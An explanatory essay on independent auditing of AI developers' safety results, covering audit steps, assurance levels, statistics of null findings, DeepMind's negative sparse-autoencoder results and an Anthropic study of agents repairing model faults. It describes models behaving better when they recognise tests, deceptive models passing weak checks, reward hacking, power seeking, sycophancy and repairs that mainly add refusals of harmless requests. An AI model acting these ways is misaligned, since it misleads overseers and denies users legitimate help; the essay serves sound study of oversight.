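# External audit of AI developers' safety results: what its absence costs and what it would add

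## What an outside audit of a safety result involves

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also study the models' risks and how to reduce them, and publish much of what they find. A safety result is a developer's published finding about a model's risk or how well a safety intervention worked. A safety intervention is a change meant to make a model safer, such as a training method, a filter on the model's inputs and outputs, or a repair of a known fault. An external audit of a safety result is an independent check of a stated claim by people who have access to non-public evidence, run their own tests, and reach conclusions the developer cannot veto.

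Developers publish safety results in research papers, in system cards (documents released with a new model that describe its behaviour and how it was tested) and in risk reports, in which a developer argues, with evidence, how large a given risk from its models is. Before publication, developers mostly check these results themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) reports that at its member companies, which are all AI developers, internal teams usually assess whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and, if it has, whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders take part in some cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. It also found that system cards often left out details of method and that some did not name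 the evaluators.

OpenAI describes third-party evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards, so there is little dispute that they are useful in principle. The complaint is that they are not the default. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

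Many safety results are negative or partial. A null finding means that a team looked for harm and found none. For example, a team might ask a model several hundred questions about making a nerve agent, and chemists might judge that none of the answers would help anybody make one. A failure report describes a safety method that did not work, as when a developer trains a model to stop flattering its users and it flatters them as much as before. A partial result means that an intervention reduced a problem without removing it, or worked only under some conditions. An example would be a filter that stops nine in ten requests for malicious code.

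### What readers can check for themselves

Some of this checking might not need an auditor if the published documents contained enough detail. In *From Claim to Check*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chaudhury examined whether an outsider could validate each of 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with the claim. Chaudhury scored the claims on a purpose-built rubric of six fields, all concerned with whether someone else could reproduce the claim. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The most common failures were ambiguous wording, an incomplete account of the test protocol, and missing access to the setting in which the developer ran the evaluation.

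Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, which seems right, because it has a small sample and a single author, who also devised the rubric. The claims concern performance and reliability as well as safety, so the 21% is not an estimate for safety results in particular. A claim that no outsider can verify may still be true.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, another ICML study, comes closer to safety results. It grades 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims come from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from the benchmarking project HELM. Mahule rated 38.1% of them well supported. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% rated well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Mahule's scale and mix of documents differ from Chaudhury's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still,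 both studies find that most claims lack enough support for an outsider to rely on them.

Better writing would fix ambiguous wording and protocols described in too little detail. Lack of access is harder to fix, because developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. For example, Brundage and colleagues note that companies withhold their threat models for chemical and biological weapons so that nobody can use them to get around the safeguards. The main argument for an audit over openness alone is that a few trusted people can examine evidence the public should not see and then publish their conclusions.

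### The steps

There were no universally accepted criteria for auditing the most capable AI systems when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. But the steps for auditing a safety intervention are fairly easy to work out from an example. Suppose a developer announces that a new training method has cut the share of conversations in which its model deceives the user from 12% to 2%.

The auditor and developer first have to agree on exactly what the claim means. "Deceives" might cover only false statements, or misleading omissions too. The 2% might be a share of ordinary conversations, or of conversations written to tempt the model into lying. The auditor should also write down in advance which results would count against the claim. Scientists call this pre-registration, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it because it stops people from choosing their criteria after seeing the data.

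An auditor also has to check which model the developer tested. A company keeps many versions of a model at once, including copies saved at different points in training, variants for particular customers, and internal research models with looser restrictions. Even a single version will behave differently if an engineer changes its standing instructions, its filters or the tools it can use. An auditor who confirms the 2% figure on a version no customer uses has confirmed little. One remedy Brundage and colleagues propose is to compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models.

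The auditor also needs all the runs, including those the developer left out. If the team trained five models with the new method and reported only the best, then 2% is the best of five results, and the typical figure might be 6%. This is probably the hardest step for an outsider, who has to suspect that a run exists before asking for it. Logs help, and so do records of computing use, because an unreported training run still took up time on the company's chips.

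Once the auditor has the evidence, they rerun the developer's test. The Frontier Model Forum classes this as confirmation, meaning a check of the developer's own work on its own terms. A rerun can turn up bugs, biased scoring, or a result that shifts when the questions are reworded slightly. It requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and even then the numbers will differ a little, because a model's output varies by chance. Confirmation can also be a methodology review, which checks whether the test measures the right thing. For example, a quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology but be a poor measure of the ability to build a weapon. A third form is a holistic review, in which the assessor follows the argument from the test results to the safety conclusion. Neither kind of review replaces a rerun. A methodology review can't catch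 a bug that appears only when the test runs, and a holistic review relies on documents that describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it does work.

Confirming a result does not show that the test was sound. If a deceptive model can easily pass the developer's test, a faithful rerun will give 2% again. So the auditor also tests the claim by a different method, which the Forum calls a robustness assessment. Outsiders bring their own tasks and measures, or they attack the safeguard as a malicious user might. According to the Forum, such attacks show that safety training often changes a model only shallowly and leaves the harmful capability accessible. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show the most it can do, because a low score may otherwise reflect only a weak test. A model that recognises a test may also behave better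 in it than it does elsewhere, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

The rerun and the new test can give different results even if nobody has made a mistake. The developer's 2% may be a correct measurement on a narrow test, while the outsiders' own test gives 8% because it catches subtler deception. An auditor who did only the rerun would have endorsed the 2% figure and missed the problem, while the new test alone could not have shown whether the developer had miscounted or measured something else. The Forum also has a category called supplementation, in which outside specialists add expertise or staff to the developer's own assessment. This can improve the assessment a good deal but does not check it, and the external experts thanked in a system card may have done nothing more.

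The auditor should also look for side effects. A model that deceives less might refuse more harmless requests, or it might have learned to mislead in ways that neither test picks up. The auditor compares the model with and without the intervention on tasks unrelated to deception, and tests the model inside the larger systems that customers use. Brundage and colleagues warn that components that are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still help carry it out when software splits the job into many small steps.

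The audit ends with a report, which Brundage and colleagues say should set out the scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The developer gets a chance to correct factual errors and add evidence, and its objections go on the record where appropriate. The company's board receives the full text. The public may get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, or a version with text removed at the developer's request. Readers of a redacted version need to know whether the missing text bears on the conclusion. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that any published evaluation should let readers judge its quality and limits, and let other evaluators repeat it where feasible.

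### Internal and external checkers

An external audit is one of several ways to check a safety result. Internal review is done by people who work for the developer, even if they are outside the team that did the work. An internal audit function is a more formal body that examines the company's controls and reports to its board. In an external review, outsiders check documents and evidence that the developer supplies, usually on a narrow question. The table compares these with an external audit. Its last column describes what an audit should look like, and existing engagements often fall short of it.

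| | Internal review | Internal audit function | External review | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | Managers | The company, with a line of report to the board | The developer | Usually the developer, under rules against shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The developer, a donor or the reviewer | Often the developer, but never in return for a particular finding |
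| What the checker can see | In principle everything | In principle everything, sometimes in tiers | What the developer supplies | Non-public evidence that the auditor asks for, within an agreed scope |
| Who sets the questions | The developer | The chief auditor, in a plan that the board approves | Usually the developer | The auditor, who can widen the inquiry as it proceeds |
| Who controls publication | The developer | The company | Whoever the contract names, often the developer | The auditor, apart from redactions of sensitive material |

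Internal review has advantages over an outside audit. Internal reviewers know how the model was developed, which tests gave trouble last time, and whom to ask. They can rerun an experiment the same afternoon without negotiating a contract or setting up a secure room, and they can look at the model's internals without risking a leak to a competitor. They can also keep up with releases more easily. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an outside audit that takes several months may describe a model that the company has already replaced. The Frontier Model Forum insists that outside assessment cannot replace internal work, and Brundage and colleagues agree, although they want far more outside assessment than the Forum does.

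The problem with internal review is that the reviewers have the same employer as the people whose work they review. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early when a launch date is near, and to groupthink, which can occur without such pressure.

An internal audit function partly addresses this worry. Banks and listed companies have long had one. Gomez and colleagues explain how an AI developer could set one up with its own staff, with hired specialists under an internal chief auditor, or wholly through an outside firm. It would cover company-wide controls that tests of a single model do not, such as who can override a decision not to release a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks its signatories to assign responsibility for giving the board this sort of assurance. Gomez and colleagues argue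 that internal audit is independent because it reports directly to the board. Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that it is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a board can learn a lot from internal audit about whether its managers are telling it the truth, while a regulator or customer who wants to know about the whole company, including the board, learns much less.

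Outside auditors, too, are independent only to a degree, mainly because of money. Even if their pay cannot depend on their findings, auditors who hope for another contract or continued access to the models have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies pick their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they call for urgent research on alternatives, with progress towards them by the end of 2026. Charitable funding avoids the financial conflict of interest, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and too small. It proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum supplying the first money. The industry would still finance the audits, but no single company would be paying for the audit of its own work.

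### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audits can follow the same steps but deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how much the auditors had to rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference explicit.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
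| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before an answer); some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed training runs; deliberate concealment |
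| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and of decisions; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable results | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and to training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
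| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new methods of evasion |

The assurance level affects which of the steps above an auditor can carry out. At AAL-1, an auditor can establish exactly what is being claimed and test the model by their own method, but has little means of finding a run that the developer left out. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for this level is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. This is also a null finding, so the reader has to ask how hard the auditor looked, just as they would ask of the developer. At AAL-2, the auditor can also reproduce a sample of the developer's own evaluations. Only at AAL-3 could an auditor state with much confidence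 that no major training run is missing from the account.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. They consider AAL-1 the highest level the industry had reached by January 2026. Among its first examples they count a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and guessed that the higher levels would become feasible in 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, meaning models no more than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

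Several of the proposal's authors work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from the access it recommends. When they wrote it, nobody had tried the scale's upper levels on a real company, so the entries for what those audits would detect are predictions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company rather than a single safety result, because a sound finding about one model can mislead people about the risk from everything else the company runs. Somebody who wants to know only whether a training method cut deception to 2% can still use the scale, provided they don't read the answer as a verdict on the company.

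### Minimum conditions for an evaluator

A more modest standard is already in use. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations whose public launch Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced, together with a new standard for independent evaluations. That standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for the evaluator's work and leaves aside how deep it goes. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write AEF-1, sums up the conditions under five headings and explains how it meets them:

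- Sufficient access and resources. SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and asks for versions without safety filters or safety training too. If the access was inadequate, its public report mentions this.
- Few conflicts of interest. It accepts money from companies only to cover the cost of an assessment, never on condition of a result, and discloses the funding.
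- Analytic autonomy. The evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the write-up.
- Transparent methods and results. Readers learn which tests the evaluator ran, with what settings, on which version of the model and for how long.
- Protection of sensitive information. Developers see the report early and can point out confidential business information for redaction. They cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio indicates whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

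SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in some respects. It keeps a set of test questions entirely private so that it can notice when a model does suspiciously well on the others. Where disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's.

These conditions would rule out much of what Brundage and colleagues found in 2025, such as unnamed evaluators and undisclosed limits on access. But compliance is voluntary, and this account of it comes from SecureBio itself. The conditions also mostly cover tests that the evaluator designs and runs, which the Frontier Model Forum calls robustness assessment. SecureBio's summary includes no requirement that developers hand over their own test runs, so an evaluator could meet the conditions under all five headings and still not know how many runs the developer had left out.

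## Why a developer's own negative or partial result settles less than it seems

A missing run, a poor test or a half-hearted attempt can change what a safety result means, even when everyone involved is honest. If a model refuses every time a team asks for weapons instructions in one blunt sentence, that null finding may reflect a weak test, because a patient user might get the instructions by splitting the request into ten innocent-looking questions. A report that a method failed may reflect a weak attempt, such as a week's work on one small model with the default settings. A partial result depends on what the team chose to measure, where it set the pass threshold, and when it stopped. For example, a filter that stops 90% of all requests for malicious code might stop only half of those from skilled attackers, and a developer could truthfully publish either figure.

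Medical researchers have the same problem with drug side effects. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advise readers of drug studies to ask how rigorously the researchers looked for harm and how well they reported it. Researchers who actively look for side effects, for instance with a checklist, find substantially more than those who wait for patients to report them. Both questions apply to tests of AI models, and the three worked examples below use invented figures to show how much depends on the answers.

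### What a clean test can rule out

In the first invented example, a developer gives a model 300 tasks in which it could sabotage the user's code, and sees no sabotage. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the model fails in less than about 1% of such tasks. The usual shortcut is the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of trials. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff apply it when a trial shows no cases of a side effect they are worried about. At a failure rate just under 1%, a model that did a million such tasks would sabotage nearly 10,000 of them.

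This calculation assumes that the test detects every failure. Suppose it detects only 30%, perhaps because the scoring software misses subtle sabotage. Then the 300 clean trials put a 1% limit only on the rate of detected failures, and the true rate could be as high as 1% divided by 0.3, or about 3.3%. The developer would need 1,000 clean trials to restore the 1% limit. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 300 different questions.

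An auditor can raise the 300 by rerunning the developer's test with more tasks, and the 30% by using a different method with better elicitation. The auditor can also measure the 30%, which the developer may never have done, by planting known failures among the transcripts and counting how many the scoring catches. Checking which version of the model the developer tested changes neither number, but it shows whether the limit applies to the model customers use.

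### What a clean report leaves open

Readers see only what a developer reports, and it may leave out some of what it found, even without intending a cover-up. An engineer might blame a bad run on a faulty set-up, change the set-up, and report only the second run. A researcher might find a mixed result too dull to write up. *Missing data as data* compares a city in which 99% of residents report that they had no burglary with one in which 10% do and the rest say nothing. Neither proves that there were no burglaries, but the first is much better evidence. A developer's unpublished runs are like the residents who said nothing, except that outsiders usually don't know how many there are.

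In the second invented example, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some harmful tendency. If it doesn't, the developer has a 95% chance of reporting "no harm found" and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If it does, there is still a 60% chance of a "no harm found" report, because the test misses the tendency or the finding goes unreported. An audit cuts that 60% to 15%. The table shows the results for 1,000 such cases, in 200 of which the model has the tendency.

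| | Developer's report alone | With an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm exists, but the report is "no harm found" | 120 | 30 |
| No harm exists, and the report is "no harm found" | 760 | 760 |
| All reports of "no harm found" | 880 | 790 |
| Chance of harm after such a report | 13.6% | 3.8% |

The developer's report is worth something, since it lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to 13.6%. But the audited report lowers it much further.

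Which audit step matters most depends on what makes up the 60%. Suppose the test misses half of all harms and the developer fails to report a fifth of the rest. If the auditor obtained every run and could publish without a veto, only the 50% that the test misses would remain, and the chance of harm after a clean report would be 11.6%. A better test that missed only 10%, with reporting unchanged, would lower that chance to 6.9%. Reaching 3.8% would require both the better test and full reporting.

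The 20% matters too. It is what the reader believed beforehand, so no audit step changes it. A reader who started at 5% would end at 3.2% without an audit and 0.8% with one, and might reasonably decide that the difference isn't worth half a million dollars. For a reader who started at 50%, the figures would be 38.7% and 13.6%. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI developers leave out unfavourable runs, so the 60% could be far too high or too low for any particular company.

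### The best of ten attempts

Partial results are especially open to the problem of counting only the successes. In the third invented example, a developer tries ten variants of a training method, none of which works. Each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck, so the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the developer publishes only the variant that appeared to work, readers will assume a 5% chance of error. A team that checks the figures after every batch of trials, and stops as soon as they look good, creates the same problem with a single variant.

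Obtaining all the runs lets readers see that 40% is the right figure, but doesn't reduce it. If the developer had named one variant in advance as the one that counted, the figure would have been 5%. The auditor can also rerun any apparent success on fresh test questions. A useless variant would then have to succeed by chance twice, and the probability that at least one of the ten does so is about 2.5%. Rerunning it on the original questions may not help, because a variant that happened to suit those questions will probably suit them again.

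### Results against the developer's interest

A developer's negative results need external audit as well as its positive ones. A company that announces its own method failed presumably didn't make the failure up, since the announcement hurts the company, but this isn't enough reason to reserve auditors' time for good news.

A report from Google DeepMind is a good test of the argument. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, announcing that they were giving less priority to research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), in which they had invested heavily. An SAE is a tool for reading a model's internal features. While processing text, a language model represents it internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. An SAE is a small additional network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few features from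 a very large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will match a concept a person can understand, such as violence or flattery.

The team asked whether SAEs could help with a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the raw activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. They expected the SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data because they thought a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

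The study used Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model whose weights DeepMind has released. The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. Some included jailbreaks (text meant to trick the model into complying). Another 3,850 prompts, from different collections and with different jailbreaks, tested whether each method still worked on unfamiliar material. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

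On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999, meaning it scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.9% of the time. A classifier that used a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A classifier that used around 20 features fit the training data but still did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

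There is little reason to suspect that the team invented any of this. They wanted the tool to work, and when the first results disappointed them, they retrained the SAEs in several ways to give them a fairer chance. But their self-interest bears only on whether they had a motive to deceive. A sincere team can still choose an unsuitable task or use a poor version of its own tool, and Smith and colleagues acknowledged both possibilities. They wrote that no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much, and that they had become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on such a task.

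Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, pressed this last point in a public exchange, arguing that SAEs could break a model's activations down perfectly into understandable concepts and still give no better classifier. On his view, the experiment tested an idea about classifiers more than it tested SAEs. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the report, replied that his view rested on several failed applications and on known flaws in SAEs, and that his team disagreed about how much weight this experiment deserved. Marks's objection is fair, because the numbers may be right even if the conclusion drawn from them is too broad.

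The report also contained a finding that favoured DeepMind. Smith and colleagues suggested that developers could use linear probes today as cheap monitors for unsafe behaviour, which is convenient for any company that has to monitor millions of conversations. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) supports part of this, as it also found that linear probes detect harmful intent well, with an AUROC above 0.9 on held-out data. But in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful in an independent set, and a threshold set on one dataset failed to carry over to another. The models and prompts were different, so this does not refute the 0.999. It does show that the choice of measure matters, because AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, while a working monitor needs a threshold.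 A reader who trusted the whole report as an admission against interest would have accepted its favourable finding without checking it.

### What others found

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the study most similar to DeepMind's report. It is not fully independent, because two of its five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also wrote the DeepMind report, and its main experiments used the same model and DeepMind's published SAEs. Still, it was a much broader test, with 113 datasets, public code and the main results repeated on a model from Meta. The team compared SAE classifiers with ordinary ones when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the training examples. For each dataset, they picked the best method on one set of examples and scored it on another, which guards against the best-of-ten problem. Adding SAEs to the available methods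 brought no consistent benefit.

The study shows how an unequal comparison can mislead. SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last word or word-fragment of a prompt, and on 19.6% when they used the whole prompt. When the team gave the rival method the whole prompt too, the SAE classifiers' share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recalled that this kept happening, although they "really wanted SAEs to win". Their disappointment is some evidence of honesty, but the result is convincing because the comparison was improved.

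Later tests of detection mostly agree with DeepMind's result. In a 2026 single-author preprint, *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, Rahman tested four open models and found that SAE features did worse than linear probes on all four. The gap ranged from 0.051 AUROC on the largest model to 0.391 on one of the smaller ones, though the larger gap looks odd because the SAE score was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing.

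The main exception is Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which describes a system that finds personal information in messages to a Japanese company's AI agent. Among classifiers trained on artificial messages, those that used SAEs handled real messages better than those that used raw activations. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference, including a larger gap between training and real data, a smaller SAE dictionary and the use of Japanese. These are plausible, but Goodfire, an interpretability company, has an interest in the tool's success, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the messages are private.

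Later work partly reversed a different negative result. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found that simple methods beat SAEs at steering, which means changing a model's internal activations to push its answers towards some topic. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried again with more carefully chosen and labelled features, and adjusted the strength of the push for each one. The SAEs then did about as well as a light form of retraining that had beaten them before, but still worse than asking the model in the prompt. So part of the original failure came from how the SAEs were used. Nobody has yet retried the detection of harmful intent in this way, but *Position* (2025) argues that all these negative results concern concepts the researchers already had in mind, and that SAEs may still be good at finding unexpected ones. Smith and colleagues made a similar exception.

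### When public replication is enough

Nobody audited DeepMind's report, and it's hard to see what a formal audit would have added to the basic claim about SAEs. The model, the original SAEs and most of the prompts were public, and the experiments take little compute. Jørgensen and Hansen could run most of theirs within a day on a single machine. The claim concerned a general method, so outsiders could test it on other models. Critics such as Marks also reviewed the methodology for free, much as an auditor would have.

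Even here, outsiders can replicate only part of the result. Some of DeepMind's unfamiliar test set was internal, so they can check the general finding but cannot reproduce the 0.999 exactly. They also cannot know about runs that DeepMind's team left out. Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar problem when they failed to reproduce a small advantage for SAEs that researchers at Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's result rested on one dataset, which Kantamneni's team did not have, so they could not tell whether it was a rare real success or the product of a weak comparison. An auditor with access to the data could probably have found out within days.

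Public replication is a reasonable substitute for an external audit when the claim is about a method, the model and data are open, the experiment is affordable, and nobody has to act on the answer soon. Many safety results meet none of these conditions. If a developer reports that its newest closed model shows no sign of sabotage, outsiders can't learn much about that model by repeating the test on another. Publishing the necessary materials may also be dangerous, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time volunteers finish.

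### Shared blind spots

An auditor who uses the developer's methods can repeat its mistakes. DeepMind's team noticed that only the harmless prompts in their training data contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A classifier could have scored well just by looking for question marks. The team found and fixed the flaw with the help of SAEs, but an outsider who built a test from the same two sets of prompts could easily have reproduced it and confirmed a high score that didn't show whether the classifier could detect harm.

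A whole field's standard measures can miss serious flaws. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that could learn little, because important parts were held at or near random values. On the standard measures, these did about as well as properly trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily people can interpret the features and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to a model. An auditor who used those measures might well have approved an SAE that had learned little.

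The second invented example shows how such overlap weakens an audit. Suppose the auditor's test, like the developer's, gives a clean result in 60% of cases where harm exists and in 95% of cases where it does not. If the two tests' errors are independent, two clean results leave a 9.1% chance of harm. If both tests are wrong in exactly the same cases, the chance stays at 13.6% and the audit adds nothing. The same happens if the model recognises both tests as tests and behaves well in each. Korznikov and colleagues' method is a partial remedy. Before relying on a test, an auditor can try it on something known to be broken. This can expose a test that passes everything, but it covers only the kinds of fault the auditor has thought to build in.

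## Anthropic's automated safety researchers and the developer's own test of their repairs

In August 2026, Anthropic released *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a safety study in which Claude models did nearly all the work and much of the checking. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, were asked to find training methods that would repair ten known faults in other models. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, found a repair for every fault, but each repair reduced its fault without removing it.

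### How the agents worked

The team chose widely studied faults that a model in everyday use might plausibly show. The agents worked on small open models, such as Google's Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the number of methods the agents tried for each fault and how far the best one moved the model towards a perfect score.

| Fault | What the model does | Methods tried | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
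| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in a deceptive wrapping | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
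| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it does not need | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | 221 | 26% |

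For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others searched for repairs in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the result. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected it if it used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it on a leaderboard, which all five agents could read before trying again.

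The score for each fault came from three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. On each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is (new score − old score) / (1 − old score). For example, the untrained model scored 0.577 on one hallucination benchmark, so a repaired model that scored about 0.79 would have closed half the gap. The team combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps would get 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average, and a method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks would get zero. The team also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's performance in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

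### What the team held out

For each fault, the team kept one further benchmark in an account the agents could not read. On all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark. That is good evidence against simple overfitting, although for power seeking and privacy the held-out questions came from another part of a benchmark the agents had already worked on. The team also used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to test further. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a different tool, Petri, as the real test.

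In Petri, which is open source, one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge grades the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs. The repaired models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault and length of conversation, and the methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The size of the improvement varied a lot. On prompt injection the average grade fell from 8.7 to 2.1. On deception it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, which is 28% of the way to 1. The same repair had closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. The two scales measure different things, but a reader who knew only the 82% would probably have expected a safer model.

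### The comparison with human researchers

The team also paid 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, to propose repairs for the same benchmarks. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas on seven of the faults. The team implemented each idea and ran the training three times. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. Chen and colleagues report that the agents' method closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%.

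Neither the team nor Anthropic treats this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not see their scores and try again. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and kept the best, which inflates their figure just as picking the best of ten variants does. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the checks of general ability and scored above zero. A second attempt might have fixed some of these. The person who proposed the best human idea on deception described its settings as starting values to tune, but had no chance to tune them.

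Anthropic's post about the study makes the difference between the agents and the humans look larger than it was by comparing the agents' 85% on deception with the humans' 20%. The 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. The best human idea closed 68% of the gap on safety alone, according to a chart in the paper. Chen and colleagues conclude more modestly that agents can find many promising methods for humans to refine. This seems right, especially as an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chips, and the researchers cost $150 an hour.

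### Side effects and failed attempts

All ten repaired models got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100. The team's check missed these losses because it used only 200 prompts, too few to detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. No single loss is statistically significant. But if the repairs had no effect on this ability, scores would be as likely to rise as to fall, and the probability of all ten falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The ten tests shared prompts and some shared a model, so the true probability is higher, but a real loss is still the likelier explanation. The reward-hacking repair, the most successful of the ten, also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Anthropic's post nevertheless describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities".

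A model can easily look safer by refusing more requests. The team saw this in two week-long runs on larger models, where the agents had to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. In the run on the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission got 48.0 on a combined scale, but the team rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed got 21.6. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run.

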